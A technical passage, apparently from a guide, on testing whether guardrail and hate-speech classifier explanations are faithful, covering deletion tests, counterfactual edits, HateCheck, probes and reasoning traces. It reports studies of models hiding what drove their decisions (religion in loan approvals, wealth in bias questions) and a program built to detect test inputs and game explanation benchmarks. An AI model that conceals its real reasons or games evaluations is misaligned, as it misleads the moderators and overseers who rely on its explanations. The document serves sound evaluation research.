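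It's odd that the annotators agreed so well with a test of influence, since they couldn't see what influenced the model. The forum classifiers suggest why. Annotators would accept the quotation "idiots" for all four. The masking test would also accept it for Insult only and Both (0.905 each), but would reject it for Mostly signature (0.072) and Either (0). We would therefore expect high agreement when a model mostly relies on the words that people expect it to use. The agreement may be good news about GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that the score would detect a model that relied on something else.

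The cut-off also made agreement easier. A non-hateful explanation with a quotation fails only if masking the quoted words changes the probability by at least 0.7, so few would fail. A stricter validation would use a classifier whose reasons the researchers already knew.

### Text unlike any real post

The invented classifiers respond only to insults and signatures, so removing a word from the post has no side effects. Real classifiers learned from whole posts, so they may respond unpredictably to a sentence with words missing, or to the single word "idiots". When the probability falls, it's hard to tell whether the missing words mattered or the text had just become strange.

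Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy an image classifier can lose because altered images look unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90% of each image with a constant value, and a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and most of the original fall came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

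Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a classifier's response to text with words removed may come from its random starting weights and other settings, not from anything it learned. They accept that, for a single trained classifier, removing the words did cause the change in its prediction. As an example, they imagine a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just a placeholder that never appeared in that training, so the model's prediction is largely arbitrary. A deletion score would still subtract that prediction from the original one.

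The placeholder causes a different problem when the classifier is a general-purpose language model, as in the HateXScore study. A post with its insult replaced by a bracketed placeholder looks much like one with a censored insult, so the model could reasonably still classify it as hateful.

#### Retraining after removal

In RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), Hooker and colleagues remove the cited features from every training and test example, train a new model from scratch, and measure how far accuracy falls. They repeat the training five times at each level of removal and compare the results with those from removing features at random.

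They checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked the useless features as most important. In an ordinary deletion test, accuracy still fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. When they retrained the model after deleting features, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

However, the retrained model is no longer the one that produced the explanation, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that accuracy may not fall if another feature carries the same information. This second problem is serious for someone looking for a shortcut. In the forum's data, both insults and signatures predict "toxic". If an evaluator removed every signature and retrained, the new classifier would learn to use insults and its accuracy might hardly change. The evaluator would then conclude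 that the signature was unimportant, even though the original classifier, Mostly signature, had relied on it for most of its verdict.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another problem, a persistent "blurriness bias" in the method's scores, and recommends using the method more cautiously.

#### Training on masked text

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the classifier on text with missing words before testing it. They add a second copy of each training example, with the same label, and randomly hide all but 5% to 50% of the copy's words. The evaluator can then test the same classifier that makes the decisions. Accuracy on normal text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on text with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

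Training on masked text also changed the scores a lot. On BoolQ, the best comprehensiveness score of any method was 72.8 out of 100 for ordinary classifiers and 47.8 for those trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues think high scores are easier to get when the edited text is unfamiliar to the classifier, because it's easier to find a set of words that pushes its output to an extreme.

An outside auditor usually can't retrain a guardrail, so this remedy is mainly for developers. But a masked copy of the forum post might contain only "via ForumApp" and still have the label "toxic". Training on many such fragments could strengthen the shortcut the developer wants to detect.

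How words are removed still matters for classifiers that nobody can retrain. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with BERT's mask placeholder or stopped the model from attending to them. Deleting the words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more on a sentiment dataset.

#### Fluent replacements

The third approach avoids damaged text by replacing the removed words with others. For example, "You guys ruined this thread. Sent via ForumApp" is an ordinary post without an insult. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to hate speech and gives each word two scores. Necessity is roughly how often the verdict changes when a language model replaces the word, sometimes along with others. Sufficiency is roughly how often the verdict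 stays the same when the language model keeps the word and replaces other parts of the text.

The language model that writes the replacements was trained only on harmless posts. Otherwise, given a word like "Muslims", it might write something hateful around it. The classifier would rightly flag the new sentence, and "Muslims" would seem sufficient for a verdict that the surrounding words had caused.

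Balkır and colleagues tested six BERT classifiers, two trained on each of three datasets by Founta, Davidson, Vidgen and their colleagues. For each dataset, one classifier was trained on labels for hate speech and the other on labels for abuse in general. They measured the sufficiency of "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences. Separately, they counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups, such as "I live with two Muslims".

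| Training data | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

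The correlation between sufficiency and the share of harmless sentences flagged is about 0.95 across the 12 combinations. The combinations aren't independent, since they involve only two groups and three datasets. Still, sufficiency scores from correctly classified hateful sentences predicted mistakes on harmless ones. LIME scores didn't reveal the problem. The average LIME score for "Muslims" in the Davidson hate classifier was slightly below zero, although that classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences.

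The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both groups, which suggests that its predictions depended little on who the target was. It flagged 37% of sentences that abused objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower.

These results also show why a good explanation score can be a sign of a flawed classifier. A sound hate-speech classifier should need the word "women" to flag "I hate women", because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but the word alone should never be enough. If an explanation cites only "Muslims" and its sufficiency gap is small, the explanation may well be faithful, but the classifier is at fault because it would flag almost anything containing the word.

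Balkır and colleagues found that the quality of fluent replacements varied and tended to fall as they replaced more of the sentence. Replacements can also change the meaning unexpectedly. In one case, "I hate" followed by a group name became "This is a subreddit I hate."

Masking can make predictable words seem unimportant, because a language model filling the gap often restores the same word. Balkır and colleagues cite a finding that BERT guesses a masked word correctly about half the time. This is a particular problem when looking for shortcuts such as a repeated signature, which is very predictable. If "ForumApp" were masked in "Sent via ForumApp", a language model that had seen the forum's posts would probably restore it, and the verdict would stay the same because the shortcut would still be there. It's safer to replace the whole signature at once and check that none of it has been restored.

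### Classifiers and explanations tuned to the test

A classifier can also get a good score by detecting test inputs and handling them differently. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by building a program around an existing classifier. A second model first decides whether the input is a normal text, the cited words alone, or a text with the cited words removed. The program sends normal texts to the original classifier. It reports complete confidence in the expected label for the cited words alone, and zero confidence in that label for a text with those words removed.

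On film reviews, the trick raised comprehensiveness for attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for normal reviews. It raised the score for randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without it.

The new scores accurately describe how the combined program responds to cut-up text, but they don't show how it decides on normal text, which is what an evaluator wants to know. The same trick could be added to Mostly signature, which would then give a low probability whenever a word was missing from the middle of a sentence but still flag harmless posts from the app.

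Developers are unlikely to build such a program by accident, but they can tune explanations to the test without intending to deceive. Hase and colleagues had a program try random sets of words for each text, usually limited to about 1,000 runs of the classifier, and keep the set with the best score. This search got a better sufficiency gap than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. Hase and colleagues accept optimising the scores directly if the classifier has been trained on masked text.

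Hsia and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that making the edited text familiar removes one known flaw but gives no positive reason to trust the scores. False-alarm rates like Balkır and colleagues' could provide such a reason, because they come from ordinary sentences that were not used to calculate the scores.

### Controls for a sound test

An evaluator who runs these tests should fix the number of cited words in advance and report comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap separately. Each should be compared with a baseline from many randomly chosen passages of the same length in the same posts. If the developers used one removal method to choose or train their explanations, the evaluator should use another. It's best to use two methods in any case, such as deletion and fluent replacement, and to read the posts where their results differ.

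The results should include log-odds where the classifier provides them, because large changes in log-odds can barely move a probability near 1. Suppose a guardrail's log-odds of "unsafe" are 9, and the cited phrase contributes 5 of them. Deleting the phrase lowers the log-odds to 4, but the probability falls only from 0.9999 to 0.982. Comprehensiveness, which is this drop in probability, is about 0.02 even though the phrase contributed more than half of the log-odds.

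The sample should also include harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flagged, which Islam and colleagues left out. These posts are especially useful for a classifier like Either. When a post contains both an insult and the signature, deleting one changes nothing because the other is still there. "Thanks, that fixed it. Sent via ForumApp" contains no insult, so deleting the signature lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.047.

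When the cited words explain little of the classifier's output, the evaluator still has to find what does. In a short post, deleting the remaining phrases one at a time may be enough. Under Mostly signature, removing "Sent via ForumApp" lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.119. Longer prompts have too many possible combinations of phrases to test, so the evaluator needs a hypothesis about the cause before choosing what to change.

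## Changing a suspected feature and checking what the explanation says

A counterfactual test starts from a feature the evaluator suspects, whether or not any explanation mentions it, whereas deletion and retention tests start from the words an explanation cites. The forum's staff know that most of their toxic training examples came from the mobile app, so they have reason to suspect the signature. They can add it to a post, see whether the verdict changes, and read the reason the classifier gives.

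### Steps of the test

The evaluator first has to name the feature precisely enough for someone else to make the edit. "The line 'Sent via ForumApp' at the end of the post" is better than "signs of mobile use". The evaluator then makes pairs of posts that differ only in that feature and runs the classifier several times on each post, because a language model may give different answers to the same text.

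*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version for yes-or-no decisions. It considers only pairs in which the decision flips, and uses McNemar's test to check whether flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Suppose adding the signature turns 30 posts from "not toxic" to "toxic" and 6 posts the other way. The test statistic is (30 − 6)²/(30 + 6) = 16, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 18 flips each way, it would be 0. A feature that makes some posts look worse and others better could also give that result, so it's worth reading the flipped pairs before clearing the feature.

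The last step is to check whether the explanations for the flipped pairs cite the feature as a reason. For a spurious feature, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Explanation cites the feature | Explanation doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict changes** | Disclosed shortcut | Concealed shortcut |
| **Verdict doesn't change** | The explanation cites something that made no difference | No fault found with this pair |

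In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that didn't. A shortcut makes an explanation incomplete only if the explanation doesn't disclose it.

Arcuschin and colleagues count a feature as concealed if the model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where changing it flips the decision. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it cited the debt-to-income ratio as its reason for rejecting one application, but approved the other, saying that the applicant's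 creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either justification would have looked reasonable to someone who saw only one application.

### Adding the signature to harmless and insulting posts

The result can depend on which posts the evaluator starts from. Here are the probabilities of "toxic" when the forum's staff add the signature to "Thanks, that fixed it." and to "You idiots ruined this thread.":

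| Classifier | Harmless post, before and after | Insulting post, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Insult only | 0.047 → 0.047 | 0.953 → 0.953 |
| Mostly signature | 0.047 → 0.881 | 0.119 → 0.953 |
| Either | 0.047 → 0.953 | 0.953 → 0.953 |
| Both | 0.047 → 0.047 | 0.047 → 0.953 |

The pairs must include some that start from harmless posts and some that start from insulting ones. If they all started from harmless posts, an evaluator would wrongly conclude that Both ignores the signature, because the signature affects its output only when the post also contains an insult. Using only insulting posts would hide Either's reliance on the signature, since its score is already high because of the insult.

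The starting post also affects what we can learn from the explanation. All four classifiers highlight "idiots" in the insulting post with the signature. For Mostly signature and Both, that highlight can't account for the flip, because the word is in both versions. The word may still be part of the reason for the decision, as it is for Both. The harmless post has no insult to highlight, so whatever Mostly signature or Either highlighted there would stand out.

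### Identity terms and HateCheck

Evaluators in moderation research most often change the name of a group. In their audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones and compared the hate-speech scores. They used 25,738 pairs built from simple templates and 9,190 built from HateXplain posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score on every service, while terms for Latino and Asian people had little effect or lowered it.

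Score differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the upper limit on scores, which means an identity term adds little when the rest of the sentence has already raised the score. Amazon's service, for instance, gave higher scores to sentences with terms for Muslims and Jews, but this effect disappeared in hateful text. The invented classifier Either behaves the same way.

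*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a standard set of such tests. It has 3,728 short English texts in 29 categories, each testing one ability, such as recognising a threat or a misspelled insult. Many come from templates that the researchers filled in with each of seven protected groups. The set also includes close contrasts, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages.

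One BERT model that Röttger and colleagues tested was right on 34.9% of the template cases about women, compared with 69.1% to 73.9% for the other six groups. Perspective API was right on about 80% for every group, but it correctly classified only 3.8% of sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Swapping one group's name for another's can't reveal that a classifier treats every group's name as a sign of hate. An evaluator also needs contrasting sentences like "I love immigrants", or versions that name an unprotected group such as artists. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

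HateCheck was designed to test verdicts, but Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, also used it to test explanations. They gave four language models 421 templates, each filled in for all seven groups, and asked for a label and a reason. To measure how much worse a model did for one group, they took its error for that group and subtracted its average error for the other six on the same template. For example, a hateful sentence that a model missed only when it was about women would score 1 for women, and one that it also missed for three other groups would score 0.5.

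All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck, but the model Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. When Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you", its explanation described the sentence as personal dislike of an individual. Its explanation for the same sentence about trans people described it as hate speech against a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates they compared for Hy4.

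The reason Hy4 gave for allowing the sentence would apply equally to the version about trans people, so it can't explain why the verdicts differed. A moderator who read only the first explanation might well have agreed with it.

But some of these pairs may differ in more than the group they mention. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to identity, so a threat against the second sounds more like a threat against a group. This could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening."

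Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women didn't shrink significantly in any model. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught before, explaining that immigrants weren't on the list. This explanation passes the test because it cited the list as the reason, and the verdicts changed when the researchers added the list.

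### From hidden cues to causal concept faithfulness

Outside moderation, researchers have used similar tests on the explanations that language models write about their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) traces the recent work to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models questions with biased contexts. Some contexts suggested an answer, while others described two people from different social groups and added weak evidence that could make either a plausible choice. Turpin and colleagues found that a model could follow a stereotype and then cite the weak evidence as its reason.

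Also in 2023, Atanasova and colleagues inserted words into a text to change the prediction, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned those words. Matton and colleagues object that this tests the explanation for the edited text, which may not reflect how faithful the model is on the original. The objection matters less when the edited text is just as realistic as the original, as it is when the edit adds the signature, because many real forum posts end with it.

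A more serious problem is that a yes-or-no test ignores the size of the effect. A shift in probability from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a change, while a shift from 0.55 to 0.95 does not. An explanation can also pass every time by mentioning every word in the text. Siegel and colleagues (2024) refined the insertion test by measuring the correlation between how much an edit affects the prediction and whether the explanation mentions it. Mentioning everything gives an explanation no advantage on this measure.

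Matton and colleagues apply the same idea to concepts, meaning pieces of information such as a person's age or gender. They define three quantities:

- **Causal effect:** how far the distribution of the model's answers moves when the concept changes, averaged over the alternative values. They measure the distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- **Explanation-implied effect:** how often the model's explanations cite the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and the edited ones.
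- **Causal concept faithfulness:** the Pearson correlation between the two effects across all the concepts in a question.

The forum post is a small example with three concepts: the insult, the signature and the topic of the thread. For simplicity, a concept's causal effect here is the change in probability when the evaluator removes it. The explanation for the original post cites only the insult.

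| Classifier | Effect of insult | Effect of signature | Effect of topic | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult only | 0.905 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mostly signature | 0.072 | 0.833 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Both | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.50 |

The score ranks three of the classifiers sensibly. It fails for the Either classifier because removing one cause leaves the other in place. Matton and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with correlated concepts and suggest changing several concepts at once.

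The researchers tested three models on 30 of the social-bias questions, with 50 responses to each version of a question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the ranking could easily be wrong, and the individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and the model has to choose which of them is incompetent or answer "undetermined". GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined", and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers removed the mentions of wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. GPT-4o's explanations never cited wealth, which had by far the largest effect on its answers.

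Matton and colleagues think the model's safety training caused this. A guardrail's verdict could similarly depend on the mention of a sensitive group while its explanation cites some other part of the prompt. GPT-3.5 had the highest score, but its explanations more often omitted the influence of a social bias, which may be the more harmful fault. A team choosing between models should therefore compare which influences each model's explanations omit, as well as the scores.

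The correlation can also be high when explanations rarely disclose an influence. If the signature were the only influence on a classifier, and its explanations cited the signature 2% of the time and never cited anything else, the correlation would be 1. It's best to publish each concept's effect and citation rate next to the correlation.

Luo and colleagues use the same measure to evaluate a repair that removes every concept the explanation didn't cite and then queries the model again. On questions where a planted hint had changed the answer, the repair raised the correlation from 0.274 to 0.873 for one model and from 0.335 to 0.924 for another. It makes the answer fit the explanation by changing the answer. If the forum's staff removed the uncited signature and reran Mostly signature, the probability would fall to 0.119, and the insult would get through. Anyone using this method in moderation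 should measure the accuracy of the new verdicts.

### Predicting the verdict on a changed post

A good explanation should help people predict what a classifier will do. Counterfactual simulatability is how well a person or another language model can predict the classifier's verdict on a changed input after reading the explanation.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in two phases. The predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then tries again with the explanation. Luo and colleagues express the improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

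gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the gain is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. A negative gain means the explanation made the predictor less accurate. On the questions with hints, Luo and colleagues found gains of −0.083 and −0.190 for the two models' ordinary explanations.

Suppose a moderator knows that a classifier flagged "You idiots ruined this thread. Sent via ForumApp" and highlighted "idiots". The moderator would expect it to flag the same insult without the signature and to pass "Thanks, that fixed it. Sent via ForumApp". Both predictions are right for the Insult only classifier and wrong for the Mostly signature classifier. Only the first is right for the Either classifier, and only the second for the Both classifier. If the Mostly signature classifier had highlighted the signature, the moderator could have predicted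 both of its verdicts correctly.

This test has two weaknesses. Even without an explanation, the moderator would probably have made the same predictions about Insult only, so a faithful explanation of a sensible classifier may not improve them. The result also depends on how the posts are changed. If none of the changes added or removed the signature, the highlight "idiots" could look useful even for a classifier that relies on the signature. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares several ways of generating the changed questions, which is a sensible precaution.

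Some researchers now train models to do well on such tests. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored one answer. A second model used the first model's reasoning to predict what the first would have answered without the cue. Hase and Potts rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions. When the prediction was wrong, they had the first model rewrite its reasoning to mention the cue's influence.

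On one dataset, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The training turns concealed shortcuts into disclosed ones, but it doesn't stop the model from following the cue. If a guardrail were trained this way, its explanation might mention the signature while the guardrail still flagged harmless posts.

The improvement carried over to persuasive cues not used in training, but barely to cues against an answer, where the combined measure of detections and false alarms rose from 53% to 57%. When Hase and Potts trained on more general changes, such as inverting the question, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Success with planted cues is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations will include other influences.

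In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on a narrower task. They showed a model its own earlier response and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed it. They ran the edits to get the right answers. The trained models improved on new kinds of prompt, including prompts with planted hints. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

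The improvement doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge, because a different model that Karvonen and colleagues trained on the same data predicted the first model's behavior equally well. If a moderator asks a guardrail whether it would have flagged a post without the signature, the answer is only a prediction. Removing the signature and running the guardrail again is more reliable.

### Confounded edits, unsuspected features and unclear mentions

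Even a small edit can change more than one thing. Adding "Sent via ForumApp" to a post makes it longer, adds a sentence and introduces a brand name. A control pair with a different signature, such as "Sent from my tablet", helps here. If that signature raises the probability just as much, the classifier is probably reacting to something more general than the ForumApp signature.

Language models often write the edited versions, and they make mistakes. Luo and colleagues found that their model often mixed up which of two people an answer referred to, so they relabelled everyone "Person 1" and "Person 2". Arcuschin and colleagues use another language model to reject features whose edits change something else as well. Karvonen and colleagues also filter out cases where trivial rewording changes the output for no apparent reason. Someone should still read a sample of the pairs, because the checking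 model can miss the same things as the model that wrote them.

The test also can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to change. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 inputs per dataset and suggest features that might affect decisions. They found influences that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as the formality of an applicant's writing. But testing many features produces false alarms, so the significance threshold has to be stricter. With 50 features, they would divide 0.05 by 50 and require a p-value below 0.001.

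Karvonen and colleagues start with surprising outputs and search for their causes. When a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, an automated investigator tried several edits. Renaming the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. Neither approach guarantees a complete list of suspected features, and an evaluator can measure how often a search misses a feature only by planting a shortcut.

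Deciding whether a written explanation mentions a feature is harder than it sounds. Consider four things that Mostly signature might write about the original post:

- "The post insults other users."
- "The post, sent via ForumApp, insults other users."
- "The post insults other users. The app it came from is not a factor."
- "The post is probably toxic because it ends 'Sent via ForumApp'."

Only the last statement discloses the shortcut. A search for "ForumApp" would also count the second, which only repeats part of the post. Arcuschin and colleagues rightly exclude such repetition, but they count a statement that a feature was "not a factor" as a mention. That suits their purpose of finding influences that a model never mentions. Evaluations of explanations need a separate category for denials, because a false denial like the third statement could mislead a moderator more than silence would.

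Wang and Song found the relevant statements by searching for fixed word patterns. This method is easy to repeat but can miss paraphrases. A language model can recognise paraphrases but may be inconsistent. With either method, two people should independently code a sample without knowing whether the verdict flipped, and report how well they agree with each other and with the automatic coding. Even when a reasoning trace clearly names the signature, the model may have reached its verdict before writing the trace, and an evaluator can check that only by changing the trace.

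## Testing whether written reasoning determines the verdict

Even when a guardrail writes its reasoning before its verdict, the verdict may already be fixed before the reasoning begins, so an evaluator has to test how the reasoning affects the verdict as well as how the input does.

### How guardrails learn to write reasoning

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with about 127,000 examples from four safety datasets that had labels but no reasons. They gave GPT-4o each prompt, the AI system's reply and the correct labels. They told it to write the steps leading to those labels and to keep the reasoning consistent with the conclusion. Then they trained Llama models to write the reasoning followed by the verdict.

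In a further stage, they sampled several outputs for each example and kept the examples whose outputs included both right and wrong verdicts. They then trained the model to prefer the outputs with right verdicts. Because this preference depended only on whether the verdict was correct, training favored a trace that reached the right label for a bad reason as much as one that reached it for a good reason.

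Suppose the forum's staff trained a guardrail this way on their data from the mobile app. They would tell GPT-4o that "You idiots ruined this thread. Sent via ForumApp" is toxic, and it would explain that the post insults other users. The guardrail could then learn to predict "toxic" from the signature, and to write about insults whenever it was going to answer "toxic". Or it could learn to find the insult, describe it and base its verdict on that description. Either behavior would fit the training data, so the training method is a good reason to test the traces, but it doesn't prove them false.

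### Training the same model without reasoning

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained one version of a small Llama model to write its reasoning before the verdict and another to give only the verdict. Both versions used the GuardReasoner data and the same optimizer and schedule, and Na repeated each run with three random seeds. The average F1 across three tasks (detecting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals) was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. LeanGuard, a smaller model of a different type that Na also trained to give only verdicts, scored 82.90.

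Liu and colleagues found a large benefit from reasoning, but their label-only baseline looks too low. Their smallest model scored 74.71 after training on labels alone and 81.01 after training on the reasoning. At recognising refusals, the label-only model scored 68.10, while a model trained on the labels of only one of the four datasets scored 87.96, so something besides the lack of reasoning must have lowered the first model's score. Na's label-only version of the same base model scored almost seven points higher overall than Liu's.

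Na's comparison is good evidence that a small guardrail doesn't need written reasoning to do well on the standard benchmarks. The paper's conclusion extends the claim to models with 3 billion parameters, but to support this Na only compared the published GuardReasoner with LeanGuard, which differs from it in much more than the reasoning.

Equal accuracy also doesn't show that written reasoning has no effect on the verdicts of the version trained to produce it. The label-only version is a separate model, and it may have learned to do internally the reasoning that the other version writes out. The two versions could disagree on many prompts and still make about the same number of mistakes.

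Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested the same guardrail, AdaGuard, with reasoning switched on and off, so they didn't need a separate model. On standard benchmarks, its average F1 was 90.0 with reasoning and 89.8 without, which agrees with Na's result. But in a version of AdaGuard built on another model, reasoning raised F1 from 21.8 to 44.9 on policies the researchers had classed as hard.

Of the cases that AdaGuard selected for reasoning late in training, it judged about 23% correctly only with the reasoning and about 17% correctly only without it. Some of these differences are due to chance, but chance alone should produce about equal numbers of each kind. The results fit Na's prediction that reasoning helps with policies that take several steps to apply. A team choosing a guardrail should therefore compare verdicts with and without reasoning on its own difficult cases.

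### Resampling the reasoning

Na also had a reasoning guardrail write several traces for each input. Taking a majority vote of the resulting verdicts changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found a similar pattern in a version of GuardReasoner that handles text and images. Two traces for the same input led to different verdicts 2.5% of the time for text and 7.8% for images. Na suggests in both papers that the reasoning may largely justify a decision the guardrail has already made.

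However, we would also expect stable verdicts if they depended on traces that usually reach the same conclusion. Suppose a guardrail's trace always determines its verdict, and 97% of its traces for a certain prompt conclude that the prompt is harmful. The probability that two traces reach different conclusions is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or 5.8%, so resampling would rarely change the verdict.

The results for text and images contain some evidence that the traces affect the verdict. In 99.8% of cases, the guardrail's score for its verdict was almost exactly 0 or 1, so the verdict was practically fixed once the guardrail had written a trace. When two traces for the same input led to different verdicts, the difference almost certainly came from the traces, because nothing else had changed. Verdicts differed for only a small share of inputs, but these are probably the borderline ones, where a moderator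 most needs an explanation.

An evaluator should read those pairs and check whether each trace argues for the verdict that follows it. It's better to compare individual verdicts than majority votes, which hide some of the changes. If two of five traces led to "safe", the majority verdict would still be "unsafe".

### Reading the verdict from internal states

At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called its hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input. If a probe can predict the verdict from a hidden state computed before the model starts its reasoning, the verdict may already be fixed at that point.

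Na trained a probe on the hidden state at the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the trace. The probe's average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end, and Na concludes that the guardrail's verdict was fixed before it wrote the trace. This is weak evidence, because the early reading was taken after the guardrail had begun writing. Confidence of 0.67 is also low given that the guardrail was about to give a nearly certain verdict, so the probe may have picked up something related to the verdict, such as the topic of the prompt. The average could also stay the same if confidence rose on some prompts and fell on others.

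Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, show another way probes can mislead. They gave language models puzzles with several possible answers and examined the hidden state just before the reasoning first named a wrong answer. In one model, a probe correctly identified 96.6% of the answers about to be named. A probe for the model's final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

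A probe could likewise give the same reading for a guardrail that is about to write "harmful" in its trace as for one that has settled on a harmful verdict. The pattern doesn't always hold, since with a different model, task and probe the final answer was much easier to read than the next answer mentioned. An evaluator can check a guardrail by training a second probe to predict the next mention of "harmful" or "harmless", then comparing the two probes on cases where that mention differs from the verdict.

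Even a good probe shows only that the hidden state contains information about the verdict, which the model may not use. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether models use this information by changing the hidden state. They studied five small language models on four yes-or-no tasks, including judging whether a social interaction is acceptable. On that task, which resembles moderation, a probe applied just before the reasoning predicted the final answer almost perfectly. The probe was least accurate on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning improved the models' accuracy most.

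The researchers then pushed the hidden state in the direction the probe associated with the opposite answer. This often flipped the model's answer, and did so more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. The information the probe found therefore probably helped produce the answer.

But Cox and colleagues kept pushing the models toward a different answer while they wrote their reasoning, so the answers may have changed because the reasoning did. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. In other cases the stated premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them, which is better evidence that the reasoning hadn't determined the answer. Pushing rarely changed the answers of a separate model designed for reasoning, so the result may not apply to every guardrail that writes out its reasoning.

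*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a related pattern in nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models often kept writing reasoning after their internal states indicated that they had settled on an answer. The measure captures when this happened, but it may miss beliefs that a model stores in a more complicated form.

### Replacing the reasoning

The most direct test is to change the model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. The result depends on whether the evaluator removes the reasoning or replaces it. When Cox and colleagues swapped the reasoning for an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. The models evidently didn't need written reasoning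 to answer those questions, but they often followed misleading reasoning when they had it.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) ran a replacement test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The 7,186 problems covered seven areas, including mathematics, computer code and legal decisions, but not moderation. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers inserted this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted only problems on which the argument contradicted the position the model had taken without it.

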